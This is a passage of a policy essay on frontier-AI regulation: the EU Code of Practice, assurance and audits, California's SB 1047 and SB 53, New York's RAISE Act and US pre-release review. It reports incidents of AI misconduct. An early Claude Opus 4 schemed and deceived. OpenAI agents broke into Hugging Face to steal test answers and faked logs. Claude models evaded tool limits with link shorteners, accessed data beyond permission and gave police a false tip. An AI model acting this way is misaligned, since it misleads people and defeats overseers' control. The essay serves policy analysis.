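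If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it and repeat the assessment. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask, or offer the model only to vetted security firms at first. These safeguards must withstand people who try to get around them. The developer must also protect the model's weights against at least disloyal insiders and a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend.

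Security firms repair software with the same skills that attackers use to break into it, so an overly broad safeguard would keep a useful tool from defenders. Samwald and colleagues recognised this problem and encouraged precise safeguards that preserve beneficial abilities. They set no limit on needless refusals, whereas a Chinese provider fails its assessment if its model refuses more than 5 per cent of acceptable questions.

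Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, with enough time, information and access, including access to a version with few or no safeguards. This requirement does not apply to a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has already passed an assessment. A developer is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

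The developer should send the AI Office a Model Report by the release date, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides the main justification straight away.

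If the gang attacks the power company after all, the developer must report the incident to the AI Office. The Act requires this "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
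| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

OpenAI has signed the Code, so these deadlines could determine whether it reported the wiki incident in time. But it is debatable whether agents leaving messages on a wiki counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and outsiders do not know when OpenAI's reporting period began. The deadlines also cover some ordinary defects. If a patient died because a discharge letter left out "not", the developer would have ten days to report the death, provided someone had told the developer about it.

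### Who signed and what it changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list, and neither is Meta. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code creates legal uncertainty and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

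Kaplan has a point about scope. Article 55 requires providers to test their models, for example, but the Code adds outside evaluators, rules on how long they may need and a duty to promote a "healthy risk culture". But the Code is voluntary, so Meta can reject these measures and meet the Act's requirements in another way. Refusing the Code doesn't seem to reduce legal uncertainty, because the Act still applies to Meta, which now has to show that its own methods are adequate without an agreed description of what counts as adequate.

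The Commission promises signatories of the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Christoph adds that the Commission will place more trust in them, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail. CSET describes the benefit as a presumption of conformity, but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory therefore has a strong argument if the Commission investigates it, but not the legal protection that a harmonised standard would provide.

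The Code was needed because the Act was vague, but signatories also have to work out what the Code itself means. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code was published, the Commission's digital department (DG CNECT) published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. Among other things, this commitment encourages companies to have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. The report includes a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarification.

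### What each technique can establish

The Code relies on several assurance techniques, and regulators and buyers use others. These techniques check different things, so evidence from one cannot simply replace evidence from another.

| Technique | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment: an organisation works out whom a system could harm, and how | The organisation considered the harms it listed | The list is complete, or the precautions will work |
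| Model evaluation: testers give a model set tasks and score the results | The model can do a task under test conditions | The model cannot do the tasks it failed |
| Red teaming: specialists attack the model's safeguards | A particular weakness exists | No other weakness exists |
| Conformity assessment: the maker or an outside body compares a product with legal requirements | The product met those requirements when someone checked | The product is safe in other respects or after an update |
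| Certification against a management standard: an outside body inspects an organisation's procedures | The organisation has the procedures and follows them | Any particular model is safe |
| Third-party audit: an outsider examines records, a model or both | The developer did what it claims, as far as the auditor could see | Anything beyond the auditor's access and instructions |
| Safety case: the developer argues from evidence that a model is safe enough for a stated use | Which claims the conclusion depends on | Those claims are true |

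In an evaluation or red-teaming exercise, one successful break-in proves that a model can break into a network, but a hundred failed attempts do not prove that it can't. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests have a similar limit. If a model answers a fraction p of such requests, the chance that it refuses all n requests in a test is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A developer whose model refuses all 300 test requests can therefore be reasonably confident only that it answers fewer than about 1 per cent of them in general use. If users made a million such requests, the model could still answer up to 10,000. This estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones that attackers will make.

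The best-known management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and ways of correcting mistakes. The organisation sets many of its own objectives, and an auditor checks whether it works towards them as planned. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and NIST does not certify compliance, so a company that claims to follow it has usually assessed itself.

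A safety case suits foundation models better in one respect, because it does not need a fixed list of tests. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The developer of an LLM might argue that the model cannot help a novice to attack a power grid, or that its safeguards would stop the attempt, and attach evidence for each claim. A reviewer can challenge the weakest claim. The Code's Model Report is similar, since the developer has to justify the release in it and state when the justification would fail. But a persuasive writer can make a poor case look strong, so the value of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it.

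Outside assessors can repeat the developer's tests and check its reasoning, or examine its safety claims by different methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading developers, argues that such work complements but does not replace internal safety processes, because a developer's own staff know the model best. The developers have an interest in this conclusion, but it is probably right, because an assessor who arrives a few weeks before release cannot undo a year of careless training.

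Even a short outside evaluation can warn a developer of a serious problem while it can still change the model. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When its instructions strongly urged it to pursue a goal, this version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version that May, in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. But Apollo's result applied to a version that customers never received, and confidence in the released version depended largely on Anthropic's own work.

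### Late standards and the people who write them

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in 2023, and they were due by August 2025. By April 2025 the two bodies expected to finish in 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who has followed the drafting from inside the standards community, attributes the delay to the task's complexity, limited resources, the need for agreement in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees, and legal requirements that no international standard had covered.

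In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional step of asking the committee to let a small group of its experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts about working methods, participation and governance. By then the delay threatened the law's timetable, and the Union later postponed most of the law's high-risk rules.

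The Code of Practice was finished much faster, in nine months, because 13 people wrote it and did not need the agreement of national standards bodies. Its drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A government that wants detailed rules soon could copy this method, but it would rely on the judgement of a few appointed experts, while the slower process gives many more people a say, at least in principle.

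Companies are well represented in that process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of the AI committee and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and only 9 per cent represented civil society. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* describes the group's complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the Union's institutions. The group objected that the standards bodies did not have to name the people drafting the standards and published no minutes, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

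The European Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting and noted that participants must follow a code of conduct, which the standards bodies remind them of at the start of each meeting. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

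Involving companies is useful because they know which tests are practical, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. The Commission also reviews each standard before giving it legal effect, which should catch any text that contradicts the law. The review is less likely to reveal that a committee repeatedly chose the cheaper of two lawful options, especially if no minutes record the other one. Publishing the minutes and paying for more people from civil society to attend would address this without excluding anyone.

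Industry has influence over the Code too, even though independent experts wrote it. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. If all of these providers adopted a weak test, it could become best practice. The Code limits this risk by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. However, the AI Office needs enough expertise to know what the state of the art is.

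### Certified companies and paid auditors

A company can follow every procedure in a management standard and still sell a dangerous model. The LLM that drops "not" from its summaries could come from a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor would check that the company tests the summaries, records the results and handles complaints. If the test was too easy to reveal the missing word, the auditor would find records of a well-run test that the model had passed.

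Supporters of process standards can reply that nobody yet knows how to set a reliable pass mark for model safety, but it is widely agreed that a company should keep records and make someone responsible for complaints. A hospital would prefer a supplier that can trace faults. The certificate becomes harmful only when buyers or officials treat it as evidence about the model, since they may then skip the checks that would have found a fault.

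Another problem with audits is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports serious faults may lose the client, and there are few other frontier developers to work for. Evidence from pollution audits suggests that payment arrangements matter a lot. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, some factories received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors hired by the factories. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

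The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This rules out a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether an ordinary fee creates dependence, particularly for a small evaluator that earns most of its income from one client. Paying evaluators from a central fund would solve the problem more directly. The AI Office can also appoint its own evaluators, and government institutes can test models without charging the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that state bodies can draw on national security expertise that private auditors lack.

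Stricter independence rules would shrink the already small pool of available evaluators. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If every model above the compute threshold needed outside evaluation, some developers would find no qualified evaluator and could use the Code's exception.

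Evaluators also depend on developers, and many get limited access to the model, little technical information and too little time. The Code addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to give selected independent researchers free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

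More access to a model does not help evaluators find a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The Code therefore requires some open-ended testing before release, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a list. After release, developers must monitor how people use the model, and an incident can force them to reassess it. Aviation learned from small failures in a similar way. This approach works for errors that appear gradually, but it offers little protection against a first failure that is catastrophic, or against harm from weights the developer has already published.

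### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its government has tried to improve the auditors instead. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to wider use of AI.

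The roadmap also found that buyers have little way of telling good assurance from bad. Existing certificates for assurance workers vary in ways that are hard to judge, and no officially accredited body issues them. The government cited World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and often cannot get the information they need because clients want to protect commercial secrets.

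The government considered three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals. Certifying methods would give buyers more consistent results, but it might suggest agreement about best practice where there is none, and would make methods harder to update. It could also exclude small firms. In cybersecurity, one widely used certification process takes six months to a year on average, and many companies avoid it because of the cost.

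An accreditation body checks the organisations that check others. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, is piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS describes this work as part of a global project. If it succeeds, a hospital could tell whether a supplier's certificate came from a competent and impartial body. The certificate would still cover the supplier's management and not its model.

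The government promised the AI assurance profession a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually a register or certificate, probably beginning with auditors. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, is now doing this work, according to *One year on*, an event notice from the technology trade association techUK. The government also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, aimed at the risks of highly capable AI.

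Better-trained auditors should help deployers that can insist on an audit, and demand is growing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, and that insurers consider it when they decide on cover. But even a well-qualified auditor still needs the developer's permission to examine a foundation model. The consortium is listing the information that auditors need so that the government can publish guidelines, but ministers have said only that they will "explore levers" to put these into practice.

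## California's two bills: one vetoed, one enacted

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to undergo an outside audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) share a compute threshold and are meant to prevent similar catastrophes, but they require very different things of developers.

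| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations, at any cost |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
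| Shutdown | Be able to stop every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Outside check | Annual audit from 2026 | No duty, but the developer discloses how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 per cent for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

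At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, so SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds nearly coincided. If the rent halved, the same training run would cost $56 million and fall outside the bill. So, unlike in Europe, cheaper chips would not have brought ever smaller developers under the law. Neither bill covers the LLM that drops the word "not", even its 400-billion-parameter version.

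### What SB 1047 demanded

Before training a model, the bill required the developer to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This was not licensing, because the developer judged the risk itself and needed no official approval. But the Attorney General could sue if the developer released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

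A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer had to consider what a shutdown would disrupt, since hospitals and power companies might come to depend on the model. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to shut off their access.

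The annual auditor would have seen the developer's unredacted documents and published a report on whether the developer had complied. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, although the state could have set rules for audits and fined an auditor that knowingly misrepresented its findings.

The 10 and 30 per cent penalties applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $112 million in computation, they came to about $11 million and $34 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's protocol with those of developers of similar models. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted this liability to customers, including standard terms that would have passed it to integrators.

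### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of actual risk. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

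Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor, in his veto message, had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a poor measure of risk can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. But they call for different remedies. If small models are dangerous, the state should extend the law to them, at some cost to small firms, rather than leave large models unregulated too.

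Newsom's point about where a model is used holds for loans or medical advice, but not for the harms SB 1047 covered. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can get it from a general chatbot at home, which no list of high-risk settings would include. The bill also did not require each use of a model to comply separately, since the developer would have done the tests once. Newsom's objection is stronger for cases where the tests found an unreasonable risk. If the developer could not reduce that risk, it would have had to withhold the model from everyone, including people who wanted it for basic functions.

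Newsom also wanted a solution based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly asked developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes the protocol fairly but leaves out the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk, which depended on judgements that few people in 2024 knew how to make.

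A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which selects models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of where they are used, and excludes all small models. His objections to a size test apply to SB 53 as much as to SB 1047, although a developer whose model is misclassified now faces little more than paperwork.

### Who answers for an altered copy

SB 1047 was hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. Such a developer cannot shut down other people's copies, and the final text did not require it to. The shutdown duty applied to models that firms directly control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted. But the developer did have to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", which included copies that other people had combined with other software, enabled a catastrophe.

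To address the objection that a developer cannot answer for what strangers do to its model, SB 1047 set a threshold at which responsibility shifted. Anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, counted as the developer of a new model and took over the duties. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computation costs about $34 million. Below the threshold, the original developer kept some responsibility.

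The definition of a derivative was poorly drafted, though. It included retrained copies only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out the cheap retraining that can remove a model's refusals, the alteration most people worried about. The developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

A developer can reasonably be held responsible for some changes that others make to its model. Before release, it can spend $50,000 removing the model's refusals and test the result. If the altered model gives a novice real help with a weapon, the developer knows that anyone with $50,000 could produce the same thing. But it could not be expected to foresee a danger that appears only after another laboratory has spent $30 million and added its own data. A court would probably have drawn the line somewhere between these cases,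 but a cautious company, not knowing where, might have kept its weights private.

If SB 1047 had led a developer to withhold a model's weights, much of the harm would have fallen on people the bill put no duties on. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's inner workings, repeat each other's experiments and look for faults without asking the developer. A hospital's integrator can retrain its own copy without sending patients' letters to another company, and can keep using it if the supplier raises its prices. The bill would not have covered open models that were cheaper to train, but it would have covered those closest to the frontier, which put the most competitive pressure on closed developers.

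The case for restricting open releases is that nobody can recall them. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said that leading developers can put filters in front of a closed model's hacking abilities, but that copies of an open model "already downloaded never will" have them. If criminals use a flaw in a closed model to do $10 million of damage a month and the developer repairs it after two months, the damage is $20 million. If the model is open and criminals keep using old copies for five years, the damage is $600 million. An error in testing therefore matters much more for an open release, which justifies more testing beforehand.

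This argument weakens once an equally capable open model is available elsewhere, because restricting another one then makes very little difference to what criminals can do. Wiener himself told the San Francisco news site Mission Local in September 2026 that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can download countless open models, many of them from overseas. California could do little about those. Its restriction would have made the most difference for a model that was clearly more capable in a dangerous field than any earlier open model.

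SB 53 avoids the dispute because it does not forbid a developer from releasing a frontier model's weights, whatever its risk assessments found, and gives the developer no duties for copies that others alter. The developer must post a transparency report by the day of release, and a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments.

### From a duty of care to a published promise

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. Lawmakers can use that evidence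 to write better rules later.

Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to match. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025), announced new disclosure duties for the largest companies. SB 1047 would have required courts to decide what care was reasonable in a field with few standards. Under SB 53, a court has the easier task of comparing what a company promised with what it did.

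Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased model weights. With each new frontier model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The European Union has similar requirements, but its AI Office can also examine the model.

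Under SB 53, a company chooses its own safety promises, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can be fined for crossing a precise limit it committed to, but a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is hard to break. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks, which should discourage the vaguest ones, but a company under pressure might accept the criticism.

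SB 53 lost most of its verification provisions before it was enacted. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that required audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough", and warns that, without a systematic check, enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

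Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the enacted law because it requires disclosure rather than particular technical methods or prior approval. Developers can therefore experiment, and the state can base later rules on demonstrated risks. This is the best reply to the worry that early rules will lock in bad methods, since a company can replace a failed method without approval. The argument does depend on the state learning about the failures.

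SB 53 requires no audits, which makes whistleblowers more important, yet it protects fewer of them than SB 1047 would have. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The law's special protection now covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Under SB 53, an engineer outside the safety team who sees a colleague hide a test result can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. But that law protects people who report illegal conduct, so it helps less if the engineer has seen something dangerous that breaks no law.

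### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose attaching rules to the developer, arguing that a model's size is a poor guide to risk. SB 53's revenue test partly follows this approach. The law still uses computation to decide who counts as a frontier developer, but most of its main duties concern the company's security, internal governance and use of its own models.

An incident in the summer of 2026 gave some support to SB 53's coverage of internal use. One of the models behind the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. A rule that took effect only on release would not have covered that model, while SB 53 already required OpenAI to have a plan for risks from internal use.

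SB 53 uses revenue to identify large developers, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested using spending on research and development. A start-up might have raised $3 billion, have no customers and spend $400 million on a training run that passes 10^26 operations. Under their measure, with a threshold of $1 billion a year, it might be covered once it had hired researchers and rented more chips. Under SB 53, it is not a large developer and needs no framework, however capable its model. It must still report critical incidents and publish a short report covering details such as the model's languages and intended uses. These duties are weak because the clause that sets the $1 million penalty names only large developers.

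Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, which firms can classify in many ways. A company knows last year's revenue, and outsiders can often check it. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. The test also spares young companies the fixed costs that burden them most. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might become catastrophically dangerous and require another law.

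The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027. Singer and colleagues treat the choice of companies as one of the main open decisions. A sensible change would be to let spending on computation also qualify a company for the upper tier, which would cover the start-up without affecting a small integrator.

### SB 53 in its first year

The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 turned those documents into enforceable commitments. The first dispute over one came in February 2026, when Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* reported an allegation that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode said the company appeared to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting a breach.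 If a company can avoid a penalty that way, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks.

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

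The hearing was about the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a message board they could use to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, in effect to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official said at the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why SB 53 might not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: stolen or altered weights that lead to injury or death, a catastrophe that has already happened, and loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke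 it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Under this definition, a developer would have no duty to report stolen weights, even those of the most dangerous model, until someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice treats the same theft as a serious breach to be reported within five days.

The official could have answered differently. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so it was hardly designed to provoke false logs. Arnold and Llerena think the remaining condition, catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy because the attack caused little damage. But SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks among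 its routes to catastrophe, and a break-in at a real company by unaided agents seems to be reasonable evidence of that danger.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and on the bill's wording he is probably right. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and it did not require injury or deception. SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because an annual audit could easily have missed a flaw in one test environment. An auditor might have learned more afterwards than METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that studied the attack but looked at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

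OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Fortune). Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. If he finds a violation, the penalty would be at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier and 0.01 per cent for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

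### Claude's actions on real websites

A less dramatic set of cases tested the reporting duty again on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and reaching data that required a fee or an access token. Claude had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching the description.

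SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report any of this. The company found minimal real-world impact, which rules out the three categories that depend on harm. The false tip misled the police, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. The link-shortening comes closest to qualifying because Claude evaded a limit on its own tools, but it is hard to argue that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The police case involved Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations, the law only encourages the company to report what the model does.

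The state might also learn of such cases through the quarterly summaries of internal use, but these cover assessments of catastrophic risk and don't have to mention a false police tip. Anthropic published the cases voluntarily, after briefing the White House and notifying the agencies. A less open company could have told nobody in California and still complied with this duty.

Requiring an urgent report every time a model fills in the wrong form would be unreasonable. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable, and officials who received thousands of trivial reports might miss a serious one. But small failures can show that a model tends to work around restrictions before it has the skill to do much damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a wider but lighter duty, under which developers would report unexpected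 behaviour and failed safeguards in periodic, aggregated form and file urgent reports only for the most severe incidents. This would add little work for a company that already writes such reviews, and the state would no longer depend on the company's willingness to publish them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on safety frameworks, although a federal law could still override the state laws.

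Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. If California's reading is correct, officials would not have learned of the Hugging Face attack any sooner under New York's shorter deadline.

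## The US federal government in 2026: a voluntary accord and bills with power to block models

Congress could replace the state laws with one national law, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump publicly opposes regulating AI, but his administration now reviews frontier models before release and has agreed to a safety accord with six companies. Three bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model.

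### From Claude Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

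No federal law required Anthropic to hold the model back. A less careful developer could have put the same model on general sale, and officials might have learned of its abilities at the same time as criminals did. Even a government that dislikes regulation therefore has a reason to see models early. In early June, about two months after the Mythos announcement, the White House issued Executive Order 14409. The timing suggests that Mythos influenced the order but does not prove it.

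The order creates a voluntary window before release in which the government can review a frontier model, mainly for national security risks. It also states that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance, so on paper a developer can release a model without the review.

### A voluntary review that works like approval

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test. Before launch, the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. Officials asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, and it agreed. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, concludes in its account of these events that they formalised a practice of government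 approval.

OpenAI granted a request, but a company may treat a request as an order if it knows the government can put pressure on those that refuse. One means of pressure is export controls, which limit the sale of technology to foreigners. In June, members of Congress from both parties asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" lay behind a decision on export controls for frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. They were concerned that such decisions could affect which models people can use.

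The review therefore works as approval in practice, at least for the leading developers, though no law requires it. It lacks the features that make a licence tolerable to applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complains that almost nobody knows what is in the framework officials use to judge models. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to find out and received 132 pages of records, but Marcus says these revealed the policy only "very partly".

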